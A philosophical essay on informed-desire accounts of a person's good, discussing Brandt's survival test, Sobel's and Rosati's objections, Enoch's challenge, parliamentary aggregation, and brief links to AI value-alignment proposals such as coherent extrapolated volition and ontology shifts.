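The advice model is the better guide to action because it allows for a person's ignorance and weaknesses, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether to keep valuing something. An adviser may want a person to have a desire merely because having it would be useful. Suppose a billionaire offers Lonnie a fortune to crave milk. Lonnie-Plus might well want him to crave it, but drinking milk would be no better for him than before. Martin's adviser might hope that he keeps his love of hoarding for another year, because losing it now would upset him. That could be good advice about managing the desire, but Martin still would not know whether a growing balance is worth loving.

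Tubert discusses a related objection from the philosopher Robert Johnson. The adviser wants the actual person to do certain things, but there may be nobody who wants to do them, since the adviser is not in her situation and she may not share the adviser's view. Tubert answers that the adviser has to work with the person's unmotivated desires, so she already has some motive to follow the advice. This is a good answer if she is choosing an action. But if she is deciding whether to keep one of those desires, asking an adviser who must take it as given doesn't help.

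If the adviser can revise these desires as well, it needs a way to tell which of them should last, and there is no agreed method. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his earlier account of what makes intrinsic desires open to reasoned criticism and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. The most direct approach is to see whether the person would still have the desire with the facts in view, which is the survival test again.

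That test has to account for Ruth's case. Her curiosity ends on the last page because she has satisfied it, and she will probably be glad she read on and start another novel. Suppose instead she learns that the author never decided who the murderer was. Her wish to find out would then end unsatisfied, because there was nothing to find out. A survival test for values should count only this second kind of loss against a desire. It should also consider the value behind the desire, since Ruth could stop wanting to know who this murderer was and still love a good puzzle.

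## When the test gives more than one answer

Someone could follow Brandt's instructions twice, without a mistake either time, and get opposite results. The test is then indeterminate, meaning that permissible ways of running it give different answers. One reason, discussed earlier, is that an honest photograph and a correct statistic can present the same fact but affect a smoker's desire differently. Some indeterminacy would remain even if everyone agreed on how vivid to make the facts, because people can learn some things only by living through them, their concerns change from year to year, and the order in which they consider the facts can affect what they want at the end.

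### Facts that a person has to live through

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is "unworkable". In a typical full-information account, the informed self has to compare all the lives open to a person, so it has to know what each would be like. Sobel asked how it could find out.

In what Sobel called the report model, the informed self learns about each life from accurate descriptions. He thought descriptions can't convey some experiences. A girl could read everything written about first kisses and still not know what hers would be like.

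She resembles Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns a new fact when she first sees red. Lewis thought she gains only abilities, such as being able to imagine red. Sobel's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because someone who can't imagine an experience is badly placed to say how much she would want it, whether she lacks a fact or an ability.

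The philosopher Anton Tupa replied in 2006 that knowing what something is like is not a way of evaluating it, so an informed self could judge a life from a complete description. That may be true of choosing between two pensions, but it is harder to believe about having a child. Sidgwick's champagne drinker shows that a person may describe a hangover perfectly well and still care little about it.

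On the experiential model, the informed self has the experiences itself. In the simplest version, it lives the possible lives one after another and remembers them all. Sobel later illustrated the problem with first kisses. To compare every first kiss a person might have, the informed self would have to experience each one *as* a first kiss, but after the first it can't experience the others that way. Whole lives raise the same difficulty. A woman who entered a convent at sixteen and never wondered about the world outside has a kind of peace that someone who remembered forty years as a jazz singer could not have.

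Sobel's amnesia model is meant to solve this. The informed self forgets everything before each life begins, lives it in ignorance of the others, and gets all its memories back after the last one. But it then judges the lives from a point of view it had in none of them. The nun's peace may look like timidity when remembered alongside the jazz clubs. Sobel saw no reason to trust that judgement over the one it made in the convent. He also thought that suddenly recovering the memories of so many lives might drive the informed self insane.

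The worry about insanity seems easier to answer, because the informed self is imaginary and we can imagine it as more resilient. But this leads to a problem that Velleman raised in his 1988 paper on Brandt. Nobody can know everything, so any fully informed version of a person must have an altered mind, and many different alterations would work. For example, we could enlarge her memory, or dull her emotions so that she can bear the memories. The resulting versions might want different things even though they know all the same facts.

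A defender can reply that Sobel's objection about the nun's peace asks for more accuracy than any comparison provides. Nobody can taste chocolate and strawberry ice cream at full strength at the same time, yet most people know which they prefer. This is a good answer if the test only supplies evidence of a person's good, since evidence can be useful without being perfect. It is less helpful if a person's good simply *is* whatever her informed self prefers, because there is then no better verdict for an imperfect one to approximate. We still have to know whether the convent should look peaceful or timid.

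By 2009, Sobel considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible available for well-being, though he did not claim to have answered every objection to them. This objection is pressing for him because he accepted that an idealization loses its rationale to the extent that it can't guarantee Sidgwick's "perfect forecast".

### One judge for incompatible lives

The American philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that nobody could occupy all the points of view that the informed self needs. Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of Rosati's article of the same name, illustrates the argument with two kinds of choice. Eating liquorice ice cream instead of peach does not change anyone's tastes, but choosing between living with sympathy for other people and living obtusely means deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle.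 An ordinary person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. A good novelist can enter the minds of a saint and a bully and still have a view about which she would rather be. Rosati could answer that the novelist appreciates the bully's life only as a kind person would, and so may miss how restful it is not to notice other people's feelings.

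The informed self's initial character also matters. If it starts out obtuse and experiences both lives on the amnesia model, it is obtuse again each time it wakes up and can make little sense of what it remembers of the sympathetic life. Perhaps the memories would gradually make it less obtuse, but then the procedure would have changed its character before it reached a verdict. Starting with a sympathetic self might have led to a different verdict.

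The test could require less information. Norlin observes that Rosati's argument applies only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options, and suggests that Rosati might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing. An obtuse man would then judge the two lives with as much understanding as he is capable of. The test would give him an answer, but the answer would probably favour whatever character he already has. It would also give little guidance to a boy of fifteen who could still develop in either direction.

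Don Loeb, another American philosopher, largely agreed with Sobel but relied more on the limits of human psychology. Learning enough to compare many lives would take lifetimes, and a person's judgement might shift each time more information arrived. The number of repetitions also matters, because going over the same material can make someone bored, bitter or indifferent. This is a problem for Brandt, who asked for repetition without specifying how much. A desire might survive ten sessions but fade after two hundred because the person is sick of the subject. Erasing the person's memory of each session would prevent the boredom, but presumably also the unlearning that Brandt wanted repetition to produce.

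### The informed selves of different years

Clare has an offer of two years' work at a research station in Antarctica. Her informed self today, who knows everything that will happen, wants her to go. Next year her sister will have a baby, and Clare will become devoted to her niece. Her informed self of next year knows the same facts but wishes she had stayed at home. They disagree because they care about different things, and more information would not resolve their disagreement.

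Sobel called this the problem of too many voices. Sidgwick avoided it by asking what a man would desire *now*, but then Clare's good changes with the date we ask. Waiting until the end of her life, when she has the most experience, may not give a single answer either, because who she is at eighty depends on what she decides at thirty-four. She might go to Antarctica or stay, and be glad of her choice either way.

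Another option is to combine the views of all of Clare's informed selves, which requires a way to weigh them against each other. Or we could insist that these selves would all agree in the end. That would need an argument, since her devotion to her niece does not rest on any mistake that information could correct.

Yudkowsky would prefer to judge possible futures by his present values, including how much weight to give the desires he would have in them. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think that taking it was an excellent idea, but he does not regard this as a reason for anyone to give him heroin now. His argument is persuasive when the later desire comes from an addiction, but less so when the present desires are the distorted ones, as they would be if Martin took the test in the week after a burglary. Clare's case is difficult because her desires in one year are no better a guide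 to what she really wants than her desires in the other.

### The order of the facts

Clare's informed selves have different concerns, but even one person can get two different results in the same afternoon, depending on the order in which she considers the facts.

Elena runs her family's farm and wants to go on farming it for its own sake. Suppose we could measure the strength of this desire and it starts at 8. Fact A is how badly the work will damage her back. Whenever she dwells on it, the desire loses half its strength. Fact B is that her grandmother planted the orchard by hand, and dwelling on that adds 2. The desire survives if it finishes at 3 or above.

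The desire survives one round in either order. If she thinks about her back and then the orchard, it falls from 8 to 4 and then rises to 6. In the other order, it rises from 8 to 10 and then falls to 5. But Brandt wanted people to think about the facts repeatedly, and here repetition widens the gap between the two results.

| Completed rounds | Back, then orchard | Orchard, then back |
|---|---|---|
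| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 2.375 |
| Settles at | 4 | 2 |

When Elena considers her back first, each round turns a strength of *x* into *x*/2 + 2. This halves the desire's distance from 4 every round, so it settles at 4. When she considers the orchard first, each round turns *x* into (*x* + 2)/2, and the desire settles at 2. So the desire survives in one order and fails in the other, however long she continues. Starting at 80 would lead to the same two figures.

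The two runs are more alike than they look in the table. In both, Elena's desire ends up swinging between 4, just after she has thought about the orchard, and 2, just after she has thought about her back, so the verdict depends on which fact she considered last. Brandt might suggest averaging, but the average also depends on the schedule. If Elena alternates strictly between the facts, the long-run average is 3, which is exactly on the line. If she tosses a coin each time to choose the fact, it is 4.

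Considering both facts at once doesn't solve the problem, because the result still depends on whether the orchard adds its 2 points before or after her back halves the total.

For many pairs of facts, the order would make no difference. If thinking about her back always took away 3 points, one round would leave the desire at 7 in either order. Order matters here because one fact changes the desire in proportion to its strength, while the other changes it by a fixed amount. In general, if A multiplies the desire by some fraction *k* and B adds *b*, the desire settles at *b*/(1 − *k*) when B comes last and at *k* times that figure when A comes last. If the pass mark falls between these two values, the order determines whether the desire passes.

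The numbers are invented, and real desires are unlikely to follow such neat rules. But extinguished responses can return after a single reminder, so the last fact a person considers may well have a large influence on the result. Sobel's ice cream expert deals with this sort of problem by varying the order of the flavours. That makes sense because the taster has a preference that the lingering toothpaste distorts. But Elena may not have a settled wish about the farm, apart from how she feels after thinking about the orchard and how she feels after thinking about her back.

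### Comparing pairs and accepting vagueness

A defender could make the informed self's task easier by having it compare only two lives at a time. It could relive each one as often as necessary and score the comparisons as in a chess tournament, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Suppose it can't choose between lives X and Y, or between Y and Z, but clearly prefers X to Z. X scores 1.5, Y scores 1 and Z scores 0.5, so the informed self can rank all three lives even though two of the comparisons were draws.

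Comparing lives in pairs works best if the only question is how good each life feels. Different informed selves should then mostly agree, because they are all reporting on the same experiences. But a full-information account asks what the informed self *wants* for the person, which may not be the life that feels best. The most enjoyable life open to someone might be that of a successful torturer, but most people's informed selves would presumably not want it for them. The earlier difficulties then return even when only two lives are compared, as with Rosati's sympathetic and obtuse lives. Comparing pairs may therefore give good evidence of how much a person would enjoy a life, but it does not define what is good for her.

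Others reply that a definition need not settle every case. No exact number of grains turns some sand into a heap, and we should distrust a definition of "heap" that specified one. Perhaps some lives are not comparable, in which case the test is right to give no answer. This is a legitimate defence of the test as a definition, since a definition should be no more precise than what it defines.

Still, Clare's predicament is not much like a borderline heap. People tend to hesitate over borderline heaps, whereas one of her informed selves firmly wants her to go and another firmly wants her to stay. How often the test gives no answer also matters. Choices about careers, children and where to live are the ones most likely to change what a person cares about, and a definition that gave no answer for most of them would be vague in the cases where people want help. Someone who uses the test only as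 evidence has less need of this reply, just as a doctor can work with an uncertain reading without deciding whether the patient's temperature is itself vague.

### A parliament of informed selves

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested that a person's informed selves could settle their differences by voting. They were responding to Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that an AI should act on humanity's informed wishes so far as these agree. To work out what humanity would want, an AI might first have to work out what individuals would want, so they asked whether Sobel's objections applied. They imagined simulating many versions of a person, starting at different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would then vote and make trades in a parliament.

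The model comes from Bostrom (2009), who proposed it for people unsure which moral theory is right. They would imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Bostrom called this a metaphor and admitted that it was "a bit under-determined".

A parliament gives Clare's informed selves a way to reach a decision. They might agree that she should go to Antarctica for one year instead of two. Each delegate lives only one life, so the model does not need amnesia between lives, but no delegate knows all the options at first hand. If most of the lives a person could lead would drive her mad, choosing delegates at random might produce a parliament of mad people. The delegates might also vote for whatever would make the actual person more like themselves. The model also does not clearly deal with delegates who think an ordinary life so poor that the actual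 person would be better off dead.

The result depends on the rules as well. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, show how much the method of combining views can matter with the case of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She divides her confidence among four moral theories:

| Theory | Her confidence | Dinners it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
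| The welfare of pigs matters too, but not that of clams | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine with clams, or lentil curry |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. If she also considers how much is at stake according to each theory, she plausibly orders the curry.

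Newberry and Ord prefer a parliament in which the delegates bargain before they vote. Each option's chance of winning then equals its share of the votes, which protects minorities who would otherwise lose every time. But Newberry and Ord note that every voting method has at least one important theoretical defect, and they regard the parliament as a family of solutions.

Suppose 60 of Elena's 100 delegates vote to keep the farm and 40 vote to sell. Under majority rule she keeps it, while under Newberry and Ord's preferred rule she has a 40% chance of selling. A lottery may be a fair way to decide, but it can't define what is good for Elena, because whether farming is good for her surely doesn't depend on the draw.

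Allocating the seats is also difficult. A moral theory gets seats according to how likely it is to be true. Elena's delegates would similarly get seats according to how likely each one is to be right about her good, which assumes that there is already a fact about what her good is. The parliament can therefore only provide evidence of that fact. Muehlhauser and Williamson offered it only as a way for an AI to find out roughly what is valuable to someone, not as an account of what makes it valuable.

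### What every run agrees on

A more cautious approach counts only results that are the same in every permissible run. A desire passes if it survives every run, fails if it survives none, and otherwise gets no verdict. The thirsty woman's wish to drink from the glass fails in any order and at any age, whether she reads the label or imagines the burning. Elena's desire gets no verdict with the pass mark at 3, but it would pass in both orders if the mark were 1.5 and fail in both if it were 5.

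This reply works for a definition if we accept that the definition is partial. Brandt would have to adjust his view slightly, because he recognised only rational and irrational desires. He could count a desire as irrational only when it fails every run, which fits his idea that rational desires are merely permitted. Elena could then rationally go on wanting to farm. But if "rationally desired" is to replace "good", Brandt also has to say whether farming is good for her, and the runs give different results on that question.

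The test's answer depends largely on which runs we allow. If we allow even one in which Elena is bored or deranged, it can block a verdict that all the others support. To exclude such runs, we need a standard for a good run, and Gibbard's diner shows how hard it is to write one without assuming something about what is worth wanting.

Agreement between runs is also evidence, particularly when the runs differ greatly. It is weaker evidence when they share a bias. Every run of the test on Martin starts with a man who grew up hungry, so they might all support his hoarding for the same bad reason.

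Yudkowsky's proposal contains a version of this rule for humanity as a whole. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, gives an example: if fully informed, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might still disagree about the best pizza toppings. *CEV*, a short online post, warns that agreement gets harder the further we extrapolate people's wishes, and suggests combining the wishes before extrapolating them. Changing the order could change the result, so order is a problem for groups too.

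Yudkowsky calls it "spread" when a person's extrapolated wishes become unpredictable. When there is too much spread, the AI "does not guess". Where humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should leave their options open. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Elena could apply the same caution by renting out the fields for a year instead of selling them. Her back would get a rest, and she would still own the orchard.

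## Why the informed self should have any say

Suppose Elena's case is simpler than it looked, and in every permissible run of the test she would want to sell the farm if she had the facts in view. A friend she trusts tells her this, and she believes it, but she still wants to go on farming for its own sake. Why should the wishes of a hypothetical, informed Elena count against her own?

### Alienation in both directions

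Railton wanted an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating". Suppose a theory held that contemplating mathematics is good for everyone, but Elena has no interest in mathematics and no amount of information would give her any. On Railton's view, contemplating mathematics could not then be part of *her* good. Noggle describes a similar intuition in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, that the goals by which we judge the success of someone's life must not be completely alien to her own. Full-information accounts are meant to respect this intuition by starting from the person's own psychology and adding facts.

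Rosati accepts the requirement but argues that these accounts violate it. Norlin illustrates her argument with a man, here called Tom, who freely points out his friends' faults. To know how uncomfortable the friends feel, Tom's informed self has to empathize with them, which Tom may be unable to do. The informed Tom might then want Tom to be more tactful, but Tom might not care. In the same way, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with chocolate.

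Sobel answers that people need not already want what is good for them. If a woman would love butter pecan ice cream once she tried it, it suits her, even though she does not want it now. Parents reason the same way when they tell a child to try something because he might like it. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be very strange for them to refuse the advice because the desires it produced would be alien.

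In all these examples, the matter depends on the person's present tastes. Butter pecan suits the woman because of the palate she already has. Tom would need a new emotional capacity before tact meant anything to him, so he seems closer to the person who hates chocolate.

Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their informed selves wanted for them. But the answer could differ from person to person, and if Rosati's requirement is right, the informed self's wishes would bear only on the good of people who cared about those wishes. Fewer things would then be good for a conceited man who didn't care what his informed self wanted than for a modest man who did.

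Both sides assume that something can be good in itself for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) rejects this assumption, arguing that all five of Rosati's arguments for it fail. If Sarch is right, tact might still be good for Tom despite his indifference to it. But Railton would also lose his main reason for consulting people's desires, so rejecting the assumption does little to help defenders of full-information accounts.

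### Rosati on authority

Rosati claims more broadly that what an informed self wants counts only if the actual person has reason to accept that self as an adviser. Knowledge alone is not enough, since a customer has to wonder whose interests a car salesman has in mind even if the salesman knows far more about cars. An informed self may start with the right concerns, but becoming fully informed could change them.

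People also have ideals about what kind of person to be. Tom may be blunt and dislike this about himself. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports Rosati's objection that full-information accounts can't deal properly with such ideals, because they identify a person with her current system of motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are part of that system. If the informed Tom starts with Tom's wish to be kind, he can take it into account when he advises Tom.

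This answers the charge that the account leaves ideals out, but it does not guarantee that ideals will survive the procedure. Tom's wish to be kind is tested along with his pleasure in being right, and exposure to the facts might weaken or eliminate either one. If the informed Tom no longer wants to be kind, the actual Tom has good reason to distrust him.

Beaulieu also argues that the changes involved in becoming informed are beneficial, which requires a standard of benefit. If a change benefits Tom because his informed self would want it, Beaulieu assumes the authority that Rosati questions. If it benefits him because it brings him closer to his ideal, then his ideal has the authority, and his informed self is worth listening to only so far as it serves that ideal.

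Rosati offered her own solution, "two-tier internalism", in 1996. On this view, a person's good depends on what she would want under improved conditions that she herself finds authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. Elena might therefore trust the advice of a version of herself who has seen the farm's accounts for the next ten years, but reject the advice of one who has lived a thousand other lives.

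This addresses Elena's question directly, but it lets people with poor judgement choose poor advisers. Even when calm, a gambler might trust only the version of himself who is on a winning streak.

Rosati turned to Brandt in a later paper, "Brandt's Notion of Therapeutic Agency" (2000). The phrase suits Brandt's procedure, which is distinctive because the person who undergoes the treatment also carries it out. Martin can picture his savings and his childhood kitchen for himself and see what he then wants, so he doesn't have to take an imaginary Martin's word for it. If hoarding loses its appeal, he will share the verdict against it, and it will no longer be alien to him.

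But Martin needs a reason to trust the procedure before he undergoes it, and he would agree with the result only afterward. Once he has stopped loving his bank balance, he will probably think the procedure went well, as would Gibbard's civil servant once he had learned to love bribes. Brandt also excluded evaluative language from the procedure, so Martin can't steer it by reminding himself that he would like to be generous.

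### Enoch's challenge

Rosati asked why a person should trust her informed self. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), Enoch asked why philosophers who base a person's good on her desires should bring in an informed self. If her desires make things good for her, the obvious ones to use are those she already has. These give absurd results, as with the thirsty woman and the bleach. Informed desires give better results, but Enoch argued that any good reason for switching to them requires giving up the idea that desires make things good. He considered four possible reasons for the switch.

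**Informed desires are more reliable.** Enoch called this the natural answer and compared it to checking the time on a watch. It assumes that there is already a right answer for the desires to match, just as there is already a correct time for the watch to match.

**Informed desires give the right answers.** Enoch granted this for the sake of argument, but replied that many theories could give the same answers. For example, a correct list of everything that is good for Elena would give all the right answers without explaining why anything on it was good for her.

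**We already defer to informed desires.** Lewis pointed out that when we are unsure whether something would be good, we try to imagine it more fully, and then trust our reaction more. But Enoch held that people imagine a new job in detail because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that its value is there to discover. They therefore treat their informed reactions as evidence of its value, not the source of it.

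A philosopher can propose that we revise the way we think about value. On this view, people ordinarily think of value as independent of their desires, but they are confused, and we should adopt a replacement that preserves the central parts of the practice. Enoch conceded that his arguments do not count against this proposal, and concluded that only revisionary theories can probably justify their appeal to ideal conditions.

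As Sobel points out, this makes Enoch's conclusion much weaker, because Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton all meant their accounts to be revisionary. Brandt's reforming definition is an especially clear example.

The concession protects Brandt from Enoch, but it means he can't tell Elena that when she asked whether farming was good for her, she was really asking about her informed desires. He has to convince her that his question is a better one to ask. She could agree that it is a useful question for psychologists and still not see why the answer should decide what she does with the farm.

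In *Normative Reasons*, Jurjako supports the revisionary approach by analogy with colour. Even if an object's colour depends on how people respond to it, we can specify ideal conditions for seeing it. A white shirt looks orange under some street lamps, but nobody thinks it has changed colour. So we can consistently say that a property depends on our responses and that some responses count for more than others.

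But the analogy with daylight doesn't help much in deciding which desires should count for more. We all know how things look in daylight, and we prefer it partly because it helps us agree on which shirt is which. Nobody, however, has ever been fully informed, and fully informed people might not agree about what to want.

### What a desire is really for

Sobel argues that Enoch overlooked the best reason for consulting informed desires. He agrees that information helps people get something right, but he thinks it helps them judge correctly what an option would be like, not how valuable it is. In his example, an ice cream expert could run a taste test double-blind, so that nobody could push the taster towards the flavour they thought he should prefer. There is already a fact about how each flavour would taste to him, and there need not be a further fact, independent of his tastes, about which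 one he ought to like best.

Sobel argues that an accurate impression of the options matters because, if wanting something makes it good for a person, we need to know whether she really wants that thing. He gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart and imagines a happy life that the two of them could never have. She does want to marry him, in the ordinary sense. But she would lose the desire if she understood what the marriage would be like, and Sobel concludes that in another sense her desire is "not genuinely for" the marriage. A desire that she would keep or acquire with an accurate picture is more truly for its object. So someone who thinks that desires make things good has a reason to give informed desires special authority.

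Sobel also mentions the idea that a person is more rational if she forms her desires in light of the facts. He sets it aside because it doesn't seem to be what the defenders of informed desires had in mind. Williams and Lewis, for instance, did not require full information.

Another justification, which Williams gave and Sobel rejects, is that anyone who deliberates rationally already has a general interest in being correctly informed. If Elena has this interest, her informed self gets its authority from a desire she has now. But the woman in Hubin's example would rather not know every thought her partner has ever had, and it is hard to see why her general interest in the facts should override that wish.

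Sobel's own reply works well for the marriage, even if the woman wants it entirely for its own sake. She can still have a false picture of what she wants, though Hume may be right that a desire itself can't be false. The reply is less convincing for some other intrinsic desires.

The tripe eater's desire would fade if he dwelt on the facts, so by Sobel's standard it is not genuinely a desire for tripe. Yet he does want the tripe on his plate. A person can be unable to bear a fact about something without being wrong about it, and only someone who is wrong about it could be said to want something else.

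Martin also knows what a growing bank balance is. If anything is wrong with his desire, it is partly how he came to have it, and he learns nothing about the balance from facts about his parents' kitchen. If the desire faded after he thought about his childhood, that would not show that he had wanted something else. Sobel therefore gives Brandt no reason to count changes produced by facts about a desire's history.

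Desires that a person does not yet have are a different case, because someone who has never wanted pineapple has no desire that could be for the wrong thing. Sobel counts desires that accurate information would create, and it seems fair to say that pineapple would be good for that person. It would be much odder to say that Tom really wants to be tactful because a more empathetic Tom would want to be.

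An anonymous referee raised a related doubt about the ice cream example. Perhaps the taster all along wanted whichever flavour he would enjoy, and the test only told him which one that was. If so, the information corrected a belief about a means and left his intrinsic desire unchanged. Sobel answers that Enoch can't make this objection, because he demands the same kind of justification for correcting beliefs about means. This may answer Enoch, but other critics can still make the objection. Enoch maintained his challenge in his reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

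### Relying on the desires a person already has

The referee's doubt suggests that we could do without an informed self by leaving a person's intrinsic desires as they are and correcting only her beliefs about how to satisfy them. Hubin calls this a "hybrid" evaluation because it combines the person's actual desires with more accurate beliefs than she has. He gives the example of a woman who likes pleasure and would come to want to skydive if cognitive psychotherapy showed her how much pleasure it would give her. Hubin denies that this hypothetical desire gives her a new reason to skydive. If she already wants pleasure and skydiving would provide it, she seems to have a reason to skydive without our considering what she would want after the procedure.

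Hubin applied the same approach to disappointment in "Hypothetical Motivation" (1996). As Sobel explains, Hubin treats a person's disappointment at getting what she thought she wanted as a sign that she never had an intrinsic desire for it. The woman who is disappointed after marrying her high school sweetheart may have wanted companionship and been wrong about where to find it.

Murphy (1999) takes a similar position on well-being in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, arguing that what is good for a person is getting what she actually desires, and that there is no principled reason to replace those desires with the ones she would have if fully informed. On this view, Elena could simply tell her friend that farming is good for her because she wants to farm.

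Enoch objects that Hubin also has to explain why only some actual desires count. Hubin seems to have a good answer. The investor in his example wants shares in Megamotors only because she wants money, so her desire for the shares adds nothing once her desire for money is counted. Noggle seems to have a harder time answering, because he gives special weight to the desires a person identifies with, and a desire she doesn't identify with may still be intrinsic.

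According to Sobel, Enoch thinks that philosophers who want to avoid alienation should start by counting *all* of a person's actual desires. But people can be alienated from desires they already have. A smoker who hates his craving would not feel more at home in a life organised around it, and he might feel much closer to the desires he would have if he had never smoked.

Disappointment poses a problem for Hubin's approach, however. Suppose Regan's artist achieves everything she hoped for and finds that she is indifferent to it. Hubin could say that she never wanted artistic achievement for its own sake. If he says this about every disappointment, nobody can be wrong to want something for its own sake, but only because he reclassifies every desire that disappoints. He could instead accept that she did want it for its own sake and had a reason to pursue it. That seems more accurate about her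 psychology, but it means her reason did not depend on whether she would like the result.

Hubin also imagines a woman who has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. On his view, this desire gives her some reason to turn on a tap even when she isn't thirsty. That seems silly but harmless. Martin's love of hoarding may have a similar history, but it keeps him from seeing his sister.

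Hubin can still criticise Martin's desire for its effects, because a person has reason to get rid of a desire that frustrates many of his others. He can also say that people sometimes have reason to acquire new desires, and he cites John Stuart Mill's paradox of happiness, which suggests that people who want above all to be happy should learn to care about other things. But if Martin wanted nothing that hoarding prevented, Hubin would have no objection to the desire. Brandt would have none either if the desire survived his procedure.

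### Choosing whom to listen to

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was once inclined to think that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. He came to doubt that such a version could have the authority he had hoped for.

Carlsmith compares people with an imaginary robot that has the goal of making paperclips written into its code. The robot's programmers can give it more information without changing this goal, but they can also read the goal, so they don't need to imagine a better-informed robot to find out what it is. People have no such written goal, only a jumble of wants, habits and principles. Philosophers use the informed self to turn this jumble into a definite set of values, so they have no earlier definite set to compare with the informed self's values to check whether it has kept the person's own.

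For all Carlsmith knows, his informed self would have a brain the size of a galaxy. It might want a world full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns, and be unable to explain the appeal to him. He would rather have a world of happy puppies, which his informed self would insist was a terrible mistake. Perhaps it understands something precious that he can't, or perhaps it no longer has much to do with him. He doubts that there is a fact about which is true.

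In another of his examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. The novel contains no false statements or errors of logic. If her informed self has to read everything, it will read the novel, become an egoist and be glad it did. We can't use Sobel's argument to decide whether her informed self should read the novel, because the altruist may already have an accurate picture of the people she wants to help.

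If the facts don't determine which procedure to use, perhaps the person's own attitudes can, as Rosati proposed. Carlsmith raises several problems for this approach. A person may be torn about which procedures to trust. It is also unclear why her attitudes about procedures should overrule her other attitudes. Suppose she wants a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't. Both are desires, and the second doesn't have more authority just because it is about the first. Finally, if whichever procedure she trusts now is automatically the right one, she can't be mistaken to trust it.

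We could ask instead which procedure she *would* trust if she were idealized, but we would first need to know how to idealize her. Her approval of a procedure after going through it isn't enough, because successful brainwashing could produce the same approval.

Carlsmith concludes that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give their hypothetical selves, which otherwise have none over them.

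He seems right that a person need not obey her informed self just because it knows more. But the choice need not be arbitrary, because what a person cares about now often gives her a reason to care about particular facts. If the informed Elena wants to sell because the soil is exhausted and the orchard is dying, Elena can hardly dismiss this as someone else's opinion, since it is important information about what she loves. But if the informed Elena wants to sell because farming bores her after sampling so many other lives, Elena can keep the farm without ignoring anything about it. Her friend has told her only that she would want to sell, so she should ask why.

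## Applying the test after a discovery changes the picture of the world

If Elena learns that her soil is exhausted and her orchard is dying, she can see at once how this bears on her desire to farm, because she loves the farm partly for its soil and trees. Some discoveries are harder to relate to a desire. A physicist could accurately describe the whole farm in terms of particles and forces without mentioning an orchard. Elena could picture that description as vividly as Brandt's test requires and still not know whether it counted for or against farming.

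Correcting a belief, as with the thirsty woman's glass, usually leaves the rest of a person's picture of the world in place. After an ontology change, the new facts may be described in terms that don't include what the person desired. She then has to find a successor for it, or decide that it has none, before she can tell what the facts mean for her desire.

### Translating a goal into a new model

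The agent that de Blanc describes has a utility function, U, which gives a number to every state of the world in the agent's old model, O₀. U covers only those states, so it no longer applies once the agent adopts a new model, O₁.

Designers could avoid this problem by giving the agent a goal about its own sensor readings, which do not depend on the model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world outside the agent, such as whether a room is warm, and not just about what the thermometer reads.

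He proposes instead to translate the new model into the old one. If φ is the translation, the agent values a new state *s* at U(φ(*s*)), the number its old rule gave to whatever *s* translates into. With a good translation, the agent can use either model in place of the other. For example, if it translates a state from O₁ into O₀, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as O₁ gives directly.

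In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. A computer search for the best translation matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. The middle place of the five had no clear counterpart, and the translation split it about equally between the two old middle places.

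That split would matter if the agent had wanted to stand in the third place from the left. The same translation would give the new fourth place a value of 1 and the new third place a value of about 0.5. But if the agent liked the third place because it was next to the right end, only the fourth will do now, and if it liked being two steps from the left end, only the third will. The translation gives the same values in both cases, because it depends on how the two corridors behave and not on what the agent liked about the place. A person can often say what she likes about the things she desires.

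### Coins, selves and pains

The computer engineer Wei Dai illustrated the problem with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects such as coins and sofas. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot crashes because its goal requires a list of objects with shapes and colours, and the new model supplies only particles.

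Dai argued that people have the same problem. In everyday life we divide the world into ourselves, other people and inanimate things, and our desires depend on this division. A selfish man favours whatever his picture of the world marks as himself. We also think of pain as something a person has in a certain amount, but a list of particles and their positions doesn't include amounts of pain.

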